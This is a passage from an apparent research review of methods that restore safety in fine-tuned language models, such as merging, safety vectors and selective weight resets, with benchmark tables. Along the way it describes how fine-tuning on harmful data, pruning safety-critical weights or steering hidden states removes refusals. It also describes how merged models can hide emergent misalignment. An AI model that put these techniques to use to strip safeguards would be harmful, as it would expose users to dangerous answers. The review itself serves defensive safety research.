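Merging lowered the rate of harmful answers in ten of the twelve cases, and the two exceptions were models that fine-tuning had barely damaged. The repair is often incomplete, though. Merging undid more than 90% of the damage to Llama's medical model but only about half of the damage to its reasoning model. The results look better on AdvBench, where every merged model answered less than 2% of the requests harmfully.

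More surprisingly, the merged models scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned models in nine of the twelve cases, and only slightly lower in the other three. In the toy example, by contrast, skill falls steadily as λ falls. Here fine-tuning had apparently changed the weights more than the task required, so undoing part of the change did not generally reduce skill. Llama's merged models also recovered most of the general instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had weakened.

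Choosing λ by task score alone can make the merged model less safe. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, and DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes and scales up the rest before averaging. Both came within about 1.3 points of the plain average on HEx-PHI, except on Llama's medical task, where 24.3% and 23.4% of their answers were harmful, against 4.1% for the plain average. They also scored slightly higher on the medical task itself. The most likely explanation is that validation picked a λ closer to the fine-tuned model for SLERP and DARE. If so, the selection rule is more to blame than the methods. Anyone who can run even a short safety test should use it when choosing λ.

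The average also held up across model sizes, in Qwen models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion. The experiments did not include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The only evidence about general usefulness is the instruction-following test, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

### Merging only the layers that moved away from safety

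The plain average shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) try to shrink only the changes that seem to have weakened safety. There is some reason to expect that merging part of a model won't harm its other abilities, because *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) found that averaging a single layer always causes an insignificant rise in loss compared with averaging the whole network.

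SafeMERGE works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, and it also uses a second LoRA model as its source of safe weights:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the task. Call the resulting change in layer i ΔW_f.
2. Separately fine-tune the aligned model on public safety data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result. Call its change in the same layer ΔW_s.
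3. Subtract the layer's weights in the pre-trained model from those in the aligned model. The difference, V, shows what alignment training changed in that layer.
4. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying a weight change by C emphasises the part of it that lies along the directions alignment training changed most.
5. Compare the task change before and after this multiplication, using ρ = cos(ΔW_f, C·ΔW_f). The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
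6. If ρ is below a threshold τ, flag the layer and replace its change with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Leave every other layer alone.

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. At a threshold of about 0.7, the method merged 28 of the 64 adapted weight matrices in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models. With α at 0.7 or 0.8, a flagged layer keeps most of its task change and takes on a small share of the safe model's change.

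The cosine measures the direction of a layer's change and ignores its size. This matters because a task often requires large changes. When Djuhera and colleagues flagged layers by distance instead, Llama 3.1's maths score on GSM8K fell from 78.2% to 42.1%.

The next table gives their main results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of prompts in DirectHarm, another set of harmful prompts, whose responses the classifier Llama Guard labeled unsafe. "Whole merge" is their version of Farn and colleagues' method.

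| Model | Harmful answers, aligned | Fine-tuned | Whole merge | SafeMERGE | Maths score, fine-tuned | Whole merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |

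On biomedical questions, SafeMERGE reduced the rate of harmful answers from 12.5–26.0% to 8.1–11.1%, and no model lost more than 0.4 points on the task. It also worked on three telecommunications datasets, where the rate for Llama 2, the worst-damaged model, fell from 36.7% to 6.9%.

In three of the four rows above, the repaired model is safer than the aligned checkpoint. The added safety comes from the second model, which answered only 1–7% of DirectHarm's requests harmfully after its extra safety training, depending on the family. SafeMERGE therefore partly transfers new safety training into the model it repairs. Its lead over the whole merge could come from the choice of layers, the safer source of weights, or both. The choice of layers does help, since safety improved further but the task score dropped as Djuhera and colleagues raised the threshold until every layer merged. How much each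 cause contributes is unclear.

Merging the whole model also looks worse here than in Farn and colleagues' experiments, where it rarely reduced performance. One reason may be that Farn and colleagues chose the merging strength λ separately for each task, while Djuhera and colleagues settled on a single value of 0.5. Another possible reason is that the formula Djuhera and colleagues print adds half of the aligned weights to the fine-tuned ones without reducing the fine-tuned share, so it isn't the average Farn and colleagues used. The 11-point loss on Qwen 2.5 is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned whole-model merge.

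SafeMERGE's results may also slightly overstate its performance, since the researchers tuned its settings on the test sets. They checked this for Llama 3.1 by choosing the threshold on a fifth of the data and testing on the rest, and got about the same threshold and similar results. The bigger drawback is that SafeMERGE relies on the pre-trained weights and a safety dataset as well as the aligned weights, whereas a plain merge needs only the aligned checkpoint. But once someone has trained the safe model, they can reuse it to repair any number of fine-tuned versions.

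### Damage from harmful data

Both studies repaired models that had been fine-tuned on harmless tasks, and harmful data does far more damage. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench rose from 0.2% to 95.4%, and the saved checkpoints moved steadily away from the aligned weights until they left the safety basin. Mixing in enough of the aligned checkpoint must restore such a model's safety, because λ = 0 is the aligned checkpoint itself, but no one has tested whether the model would keep any of its task skill.

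Merging can also make a model look safer than it is. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) studied four models in which training on bad advice, such as medical or financial advice, had caused emergent misalignment. It merged each one with an unrelated, harmless adapter, which shrinks the harmful change much as averaging with an aligned checkpoint does, but also adds the other adapter's changes. The broad misalignment faded first, while the bad advice the models had been trained to give lasted longer. Someone who tested such a merge only with general questions could easily conclude that it had worked, even though the model still gave dangerous medical advice. The test has to include the subject of the bad data, which the person repairing the model may not know.

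### Uncorrupted is not the same as aligned

The pre-trained model is the wrong one to mix in, even though it is undamaged and shares an ancestor with its aligned version. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed in pre-trained weights for a reason unrelated to safety. Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and the pre-trained weights make their confidence match their accuracy better. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, an even mixture of the two versions of Gemma 3 12B had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model and scored 44.1%, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model.

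The researchers also measured what this did to safety, using ToxiGen, a benchmark built from machine-written hate speech. A higher score means a safer model:

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (pre-trained model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Most of the loss came from raising the pre-trained model's share of the mixture from zero to 10%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, which is expected because models gain this knowledge in pre-training. Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. Their Qwen results don't quite support this, since every mixture scored slightly below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen.

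The sudden drop also limits what we can conclude from the safety basin. Peng and colleagues found that refusals held steady near the aligned end of the line between Llama 2's pre-trained and chat versions. The two results come from different models and tests, and ToxiGen does not measure refusals. A merged model may therefore keep refusing harmful requests after losing some other part of its safety training.

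Some damaged models have no aligned earlier version to mix in. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) studied adapters trained directly on pre-trained models. Across seven such models, adding an adapter for a specialist subject gave an average attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% when the adapter's training had included safety data. Averaging these models with their pre-trained versions would weaken the specialist skill without restoring safety, because the pre-trained versions never refused harmful requests.

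A published model labeled "instruct" is not necessarily a good reference for restoring safety. Djuhera and colleagues warn that Mistral 7B Instruct is not inherently safety-aligned, which fits the high attack success rate (ASR) that Zhang, He and colleagues measured before fine-tuning it. Mixing its weights back in, however carefully, should restore safety only to that original level.

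## Can safety be added back as a vector of weight changes?

One could keep the fine-tuned weights and add only the change that restores safety, instead of averaging them with the aligned checkpoint. This requires a set of weight changes that makes a model safer, does little else, and works when added to a model it didn't come from.

### Adding and subtracting behaviours

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before:

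τ = θ_after − θ_before.

A task vector τ is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding cτ to a model of the same architecture strengthens the fine-tuned behaviour if c is positive and weakens it if c is negative. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Fine-tuning the model on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments cut the share only to 1.8%.

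Adding task vectors also worked. An image classifier with two task vectors added reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and one with all eight vectors reached 91.2%. This is probably because vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, except when the tasks were similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Moving the model along one vector therefore hardly moved it along another. If a safety vector is also nearly at right angles to the vector for a task, adding it should barely affect the model's skill at that task.

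### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, turned this into a repair called RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning does two separate things: it adds the useful change, and it moves the model some distance away from safety. If v is the safety vector and "ideal" is the fine-tuned model with no safety lost, then

compromised = ideal − λv,

where λ measures the damage. Adding γv gives

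repaired = ideal − λv + γv = ideal − (λ − γ)v.

The repair is exact if γ equals λ. If λ is 0.8, a γ of 0.5 leaves the repair 0.3v short, and a γ of 1 overshoots by 0.2v. Because λ differs between models and the derivation gives no way to measure it, the repairer has to choose γ by testing or use a fixed value.

The method assumes that all of the lost safety lies along v and none of the new skill does. The equation alone does little to support this, since any weight change can be split into a part along v and a remainder.

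The vector v is the weights of the aligned checkpoint minus those of an unsafe model. For the unsafe model, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a copy of the aligned checkpoint that they had trained to be unsafe. Such a copy stays mostly as helpful as the original, so the difference should mainly reflect safety. They didn't subtract the pre-trained model because preference training teaches helpfulness and safety together, so that difference would reflect both.

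RESTA can optionally apply the drop-and-rescale method DARE to the task vector before adding the safety vector, and Farn and colleagues also tried this. DARE sets each weight change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), so the expected change in each weight stays the same. With p = 0.3, about 30% of the changes become zero and the rest grow by 43%. This is meant to leave fewer weight changes that interfere with the safety vector.

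Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and maths. They set γ to 0.5 throughout and used GPT-4 as the judge. RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in the LoRA fine-tuned models and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones, averaged over the five datasets and three outside sets of harmful questions. The aligned checkpoint's share was about 1.5%, so only the fully fine-tuned models returned to its level. The 5.1% figure includes drop-and-rescale, which did little by itself; without it, the average was 6.2%.

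The repair lowered task scores slightly, by an average of 2.4% of their value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. It was less effective in other languages. On Vietnamese translations of the researchers' own harmful questions, LoRA models gave harmful answers 53.6% of the time before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the aligned checkpoint. On Chinese translations, the share fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the aligned checkpoint.

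### What else the vector carries

A real safety vector is unlikely to contain only safety. Suppose it is v + k, where k is everything else that training the unsafe copy changed, with its sign reversed. Then the repaired model is

ideal − (λ − γ)v + γk.

Raising γ reduces the safety error until γ reaches λ, but the side effect γk keeps growing. A badly damaged model needs a large γ, so it also has the largest side effects.

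Later tests showed that RESTA can erase much of what a model gained from fine-tuning, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had not seen. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, applied RESTA to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, after full fine-tuning on maths. Its GSM8K score fell from 15.1% to 2.9%, close to the 1.3% it had scored before fine-tuning. A Hindi model also lost nearly all of its gain from fine-tuning. With LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, the maths score fell from 10.3% to 7.1%. In the original experiments, RESTA left Llama 2's maths score unchanged after LoRA and slightly raised it after full fine-tuning. The side effects seem to depend on the model and the vector, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

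Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further on a dataset of jailbreaks to make it safer. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only a selected part of the resulting weight change to the original model, it gained the same safety and lost nothing on either test.

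### Choosing which task changes to keep

Yi and colleagues' own method, subspace-oriented model fusion or SOMF, avoids the side effects of a safety vector by not using one. It starts from the aligned checkpoint and adds back only part of the task vector:

repaired = aligned checkpoint + c(m ⊙ τ).

Here c scales the task change, m is a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the weight returns to its aligned value. Where the mask is 1 and c = 1, the weight keeps its full task change. This amounts to averaging the aligned and fine-tuned models with a separate mixing strength for each weight.

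The method learns the mask from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request:

1. Give each weight a trainable number w. The probability of keeping that weight's change is σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).
2. Replace the yes-or-no choice with a smooth one that training can adjust: m = σ((w + log(u/(1 − u)))/T), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A small T pushes m towards 0 or 1.
3. Build the repaired model with this mask and adjust w so that the safe answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. The model's own weights stay fixed.
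4. Use the resulting mask as it is, or round it so that each change is either kept or dropped.

Yi and colleagues had a judge model compare each model's answers with those of a version that had no safety training. The score is wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons. LoRA fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model cut the average score on CatQA, Bhardwaj and colleagues' set of harmful questions, from 76 to 37. RESTA raised it to 52, and the two versions of SOMF raised it to 70 and 77. On a second set of questions, BeaverTails, the aligned model scored 53, RESTA 9 and SOMF 28–34, so SOMF only partly restored safety there.

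After full fine-tuning of TinyLlama, the scores for the separate tasks show that SOMF did better than RESTA on CatQA but not on BeaverTails. Its advantage in utility was clearer. The model that RESTA reduced to 2.9% in maths scored 15.2–15.5% with SOMF. SOMF needs the aligned checkpoint and a trustworthy set of answer pairs, but it doesn't require creating an unsafe model.

### Keeping only the safety directions

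LSSF, by contrast, keeps the safety vector and filters it. It assumes that a layer handles harmful requests through a few directions in its output, so the useful part of the safety vector should lie in those directions.

1. Compute the safety vector δ as in RESTA, from the aligned checkpoint and a deliberately unsafe copy.
2. Run 128 harmful requests, each followed by the aligned model's own refusal, through the aligned model. Record and standardise the outputs of each layer.
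3. Apply singular value decomposition to these outputs. This finds a list of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … and a singular value for each, σ₁, σ₂, …, which measures how much of the output lies along it.
4. Keep the first r directions and discard the part of δ that lies outside them. In matrix form this is Pδ, with P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions kept. LSSF can also give extra weight to the strongest ones.
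5. Add the filtered vector to the fine-tuned model.

The number of directions r is different for each layer, because some layers hold more safety information than others. LSSF sets it by entropy, a measure of how widely the output is spread over the directions. The share of direction i is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and the first r directions contribute

H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r).

LSSF keeps enough directions for H_r to exceed a chosen fraction η of the total. Suppose the shares are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.25, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.15, for a total of 0.87. With η = 0.5, LSSF keeps two directions, because the first contributes only 29% of the total. With η = 0.8, it keeps three. A rule based on the shares alone would keep only one direction at a threshold of 0.5, so the entropy rule is more likely to keep weaker directions.

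Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on models fine-tuned with LoRA for two classification tasks and on models fully fine-tuned to answer medical questions. They mixed some harmful examples into the training data. The task score in the table is accuracy for the classification tasks and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers, for the medical questions. All scores are out of 100.

| Model and task | Task score, fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF | AdvBench refusals, fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
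|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yahoo Answers | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 44 | 18 | 42 | 11 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news topics | 91 | 92 | 92 | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Yahoo Answers | 68 | 63 | 68 | 20 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 44 | 34 | 42 | 21 | 99 | 99 |

RESTA did well on Qwen's news classifier but badly on every Llama model. On the Yahoo Answers task, it cut Llama's accuracy by more than half, and the model still failed to refuse two-thirds of the harmful requests. Filtering the vector solved both problems, but neither accuracy nor the refusal rate on harmful requests measures over-refusal.

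### Training the vector to do its job

RESTA and LSSF both get their vector by subtracting one model from another, and hope that it works on models neither has met. TRACE, from Li and colleagues, trains the vector for that purpose. It is meant for a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can't predict what data they will bring or how long they will train. The company makes one patch for each base model and adds it to every customer's version. The patch is a LoRA adapter, which starts at zero and learns as follows:

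1. Switch the patch off and train the model for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. This imitates a customer's model drifting away from safety.
2. Freeze the drifting model and switch the patch on. Train only the patch, so that the combination refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones.
3. Return to step 1, with the model a little more damaged than before. Go through the data ten times.
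4. Discard the damaged model and keep the patch.

Li and colleagues tested the patch on models that customers had fully fine-tuned on harmful data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests:

| Customer's training data | Llama 3.1 8B, no repair | RESTA | TRACE | Qwen 3.5 9B, no repair | RESTA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 | 99 | 100 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
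| 500 harmful examples | 10 | 15 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 8 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 100 |

RESTA's results on Llama are what one would expect if λ had outgrown a fixed γ, although the three datasets differ in content as well as size. Raising γ doesn't solve the problem, because it damages harmless customers' models, such as the dialogue summariser. With TRACE's patch, safety stayed at 98.7% or higher even when customers trained for 30 epochs (passes through their data). When customers mixed harmful examples with a real task, at least 94% of answers were safe. In all these comparisons, task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's.

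Two further experiments help explain the difference. In the first, Li and colleagues kept RESTA's simple addition but replaced its vector with the TRACE patch. Safety rose from 74.4% to 97.8%, and the summariser score rose from 6.3% to 46.3%. So adding a fixed set of weight changes can work well, and most of the problem with RESTA was the vector it added.

The second experiment left out parts of the training. A patch trained only on the undamaged model gave 16.0% safe answers, and one trained only on the most damaged model gave 9.0%, which was no better than leaving the model unrepaired. Training the patch on many stages of damage was essential. Leaving ordinary data out of either step was worse still, because the patched model just repeated the same tokens.

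The patch takes about 21 minutes to prepare for each base model and 0.4 seconds to apply to each customer's model. It requires the aligned weights, harmful requests paired with refusals, and ordinary task data. The main gap in the evidence is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. TRACE trains the patch to give a single fixed refusal sentence, and Li and colleagues leave borderline requests to future work. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points, so it clearly doesn't refuse everything, but exam questions rarely look dangerous, which makes the score weak evidence about borderline requests.

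### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

The aligned model can also supply a direction in its hidden states instead of a difference in weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do this with a method called SPECTRA, which needs neither training nor an unsafe copy. They average the aligned model's hidden states on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. This gives a refusal direction r, and they check that removing it suppresses refusals and that adding it causes them. They then change selected weight matrices W in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

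W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

As in LSSF, Π keeps only the output directions most active on harmful requests. A layer that used to output h now outputs h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The added push towards refusal is therefore large when h resembles the layer's usual output on harmful text, and should be close to zero otherwise.

The repair worked better on Gemma 2 9B than on Llama 2 7B. On harmful financial questions, the Gemma finance model's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, while the Llama finance model's fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. The two medical models improved from 20.0% to 5.4% and from 28.8% to 11.6%. Task scores rose or fell by about 3 points at most. Refusals of 1,000 ordinary instructions rose by no more than 1.3 points, whereas SafeMERGE, the layer-by-layer merge, raised them by 11–19 points in the same comparison. These instructions are easier than XSTest's alarming-sounding ones,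 so the small increase is only partly reassuring.

SPECTRA still depends on the aligned model. Chhabra and colleagues tried using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction on the medical Llama, in a simpler version of the method that omits Π. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to defeat refusals succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 4% when they used the aligned model's direction and 31% with no repair. Like Lee and colleagues, they found that the refusal signal had faded in earlier layers. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage later in the network without repairing its source.

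### Trusted data in place of aligned weights

Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), subtracts two opposite fine-tunes. One copy of a model learns the desired behaviour, another learns its opposite, and the steering vector is

w = θ_good − θ_bad.

Training both copies of the model removes some unwanted content from the safety vector. If both datasets have the same topics, format and answer length, both copies learn these, and subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels them. In RESTA, only the unsafe copy gets extra training, so anything it learns besides unsafe behavior also ends up in the vector.

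In principle, this method can use trusted data instead of aligned weights, because both copies can start from the compromised model. But the repairer has to trust that the two datasets differ in the intended behaviour and in little else. If an aligned model wrote the good answers, the repair still depends on that model as a teacher. As with any repair from trusted data, the vector covers only the behaviour that the data illustrate.

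Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ordinary task vectors in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, using three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. These traits are closer to changed values than to lost refusals. They instructed each model to show a trait, then tested whether subtracting that trait's vector suppressed it. A judge model scored the trait from 0 to 100, and the maths scores are from GSM8K.

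| Model and trait | Trait, no edit | Task vector | Contrastive vector | Maths, no edit | Task vector | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 15.7 |
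| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |

The contrastive vector suppressed the trait more strongly in all six cases, but in two of them it ruined the model's ability to do maths. Perin and colleagues had chosen each vector's strength for adding the trait and then reversed the sign, so a lower strength might have avoided this. Still, cancelling what the two datasets share doesn't guarantee a vector that changes only the trait.

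They also subtracted all three vectors from Llama at once, which directly tests whether effects in weight space add up. Separately, the three ordinary task vectors had lowered the maths score by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points, so together they should have lowered it by about 3 if the effects added up. Instead it fell by 44 points, from 77.1 to 32.9. Hallucination also rose again, from 26.0 with only its own vector subtracted to 44.7 with all three. Side effects that are negligible for one vector can therefore become severe when someone combines several, for example to repair refusals and sycophancy in the same model.

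This failure can be avoided. Perin and colleagues' own vectors, which they compute from a model's hidden states without any fine-tuning, suppressed all three traits at once and left Llama's maths score at 79.2. Making these vectors takes only the model, prompts that bring out or suppress the trait, and a judge to filter the answers, so there is little that has to be trusted. However, the comparison used intact models that were told to misbehave. A model compromised by fine-tuning misbehaves without being told to, and may not produce the good answers that the calculation needs.

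## Can the damaged weights be found and repaired on their own?

SafeMERGE repairs only some layers of a model, while other methods select individual weights to repair. If safe behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, repairing only those could restore it while keeping nearly everything the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Score, select and change

Methods for this kind of repair generally start by scoring every weight for its role in safety, and may also score its role in the task. They use the scores to select some of the weights, then change only those by copying their values from an aligned model, setting them to zero or adjusting them.

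Most of the scores come from research on pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting the weights it can best do without. The Wanda score multiplies a weight's size by the size of the input it receives, as SafeReAct does. The SNIP score is

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L as the weight w changes. It estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. Suppose L is the loss on a set of refusals. A weight of 0.02 with a slope of 3 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.01 scores only 0.005, so the smaller weight matters more to refusing.

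A high score on refusals doesn't show that a weight is specific to safety, because some weights matter to everything the model writes. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama 2's chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary instructions, which made up about 3% of the model. Setting these weights to zero raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90% and barely affected general ability.

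Wei and colleagues call a single weight a "neuron", though the word more often means a unit that combines many weighted inputs into one output, its activation.

### Resetting weights to their aligned values

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, partially roll a model back to its aligned checkpoint, restoring a few weights at a time. They choose the weights based on how the model represents harmful requests. To capture this representation, they average the hidden states at the last token of 256 harmful prompts, taken at a layer two-thirds of the way up the model, and call the result the harmful direction.

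Pushing the hidden states of five aligned models away from the harmful direction and towards the average for harmless prompts raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0–12% to 45–82%.

The repair works as follows:

1. Compute the harmful direction in the aligned and fine-tuned models, and measure the cosine between the two.
2. For each weight up to the chosen layer, calculate which way it would have to move to increase that cosine.
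3. Treat the weight as a candidate if this movement would take it towards its aligned value.
4. Reset the 0.2% of candidates with the steepest slopes to exactly their aligned values.
5. Repeat up to 20 times. After the first five rounds, check the task score each time, and stop if it has dropped by more than 5%.

Suppose a weight was 0.10 in the aligned model and is now 0.13. The method can reset it to 0.10 if lowering it would bring the two directions together, but leaves it alone if raising it would. Even 20 rounds can reset at most 4% of the model's weights.

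If the first five rounds have already reduced task performance too much, the method starts again and, in each round, undoes the fifth of the resets that matter most for harmless prompts. The paper confusingly calls this step "rollback". Only 9 of the 125 repairs needed it.

Those 125 models came from training five aligned models on five tasks, with up to 1,500 harmful examples mixed in. On average, the repair cut harmful answers from 33.3% to 1.7%, and the models lost 2.9% of their task scores. Adjusting only selected weights helped keep this loss small. When Yang and colleagues instead adjusted all the weights of one Llama 2 model, with a penalty on the size of the changes, its score at detecting toxic text fell from 65.5% to 48.0%. It fell only to 62.3% when they adjusted just the selected weights.

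A harsher test used 100 harmful examples and no real task. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that each model answered harmfully:

| Model | Aligned checkpoint | After harmful training | After partial rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 63.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.5 | 71.5 | 1.8 |

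The Mistral result is suspiciously good, because resetting a few weights to their aligned values made the model far safer than the aligned checkpoint. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the repair also moves the hidden states for harmless prompts towards the harmful direction. In the main experiment, the repair left these states closer to that direction than they were in the aligned checkpoint for all five models. For Llama 2 13B, the cosine similarity was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.94 after the repair. A model that refuses too much would probably show the same pattern, and the researchers report no test of over-refusal.

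Calibrating the method on 16 harmful prompts instead of 256, or on 2 categories of harm instead of 14, made little difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this to using a late layer, where the hidden state mostly encodes that a request is harmful, not what kind of harm it involves.

### Transplanting weights from a strengthened model

The team behind SOMF copies weights from a model that is safer than the aligned checkpoint. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, build this reference by extrapolation. They take the model's LoRA weights before and after preference training and continue in the same direction:

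W_strong = (1 + β)W_after − βW_before, with β = 0.9.

If preference training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14, its value in the strengthened model is 0.176. The repair then has three steps:

1. Run safety examples through the strengthened model and find the main directions in each layer's output, much as LSSF does. Keep only the part of the weights that produces output in those directions, and mark the largest 20% of the resulting values as the safety region.
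2. Compare each layer's safety region in the fine-tuned and strengthened models, using the cosine between them. Pick roughly half the layers by a weighted lottery that favours those where the regions differ most.
3. In the chosen layers, replace the weights in the safety region with those of the strengthened model. Leave the other 80% as they are.

Yi and colleagues aligned Llama 3 8B themselves, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, using data in which 1–30% of the examples were harmful. On average, NLSR reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 61.1% to 22.8%, a large but incomplete improvement. Classification accuracy stayed at about 95%.

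The choice of weights mattered. With 5% harmful data, the damaged model gave harmful answers to 56.6% of requests. Transplanting random regions reduced this to 46.1%, regions chosen by SNIP or Wanda to 30–31%, and those chosen by NLSR to 20.4%.

NLSR's results also depended on the strength of the reference. Without extrapolation, the rate of harmful answers after repair was 14.5 points higher than with it in a news classifier and 16.4 points higher in a maths model. So some of NLSR's gain, like SafeMERGE's, is safety that the aligned checkpoint never had. A weak reference also limits the repair. When the original alignment used only example answers, with no preference training, NLSR lowered harmful answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

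### Removing the changes that work against safety

IRR, which stands for "identify, remove and recalibrate", scores the changes that fine-tuning made. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, start with the same kind of safety vector as RESTA. They don't add it to the model but use it to find out which task changes point the wrong way:

1. Flag every weight that fine-tuning moved in the opposite direction to the safety vector. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.03 and the vector's value there is −0.01, the two conflict.
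2. Score how much each weight matters to refusing. The score is the average of (∂ log p/∂w)², where p is the probability that the aligned model gives its own refusal to a harmful question. This is known as the Fisher score.
3. Among the flagged weights, take a chosen percentage with the highest scores and return them to their values before fine-tuning.
4. Adjust the remaining weights to make up for the skill this removes.

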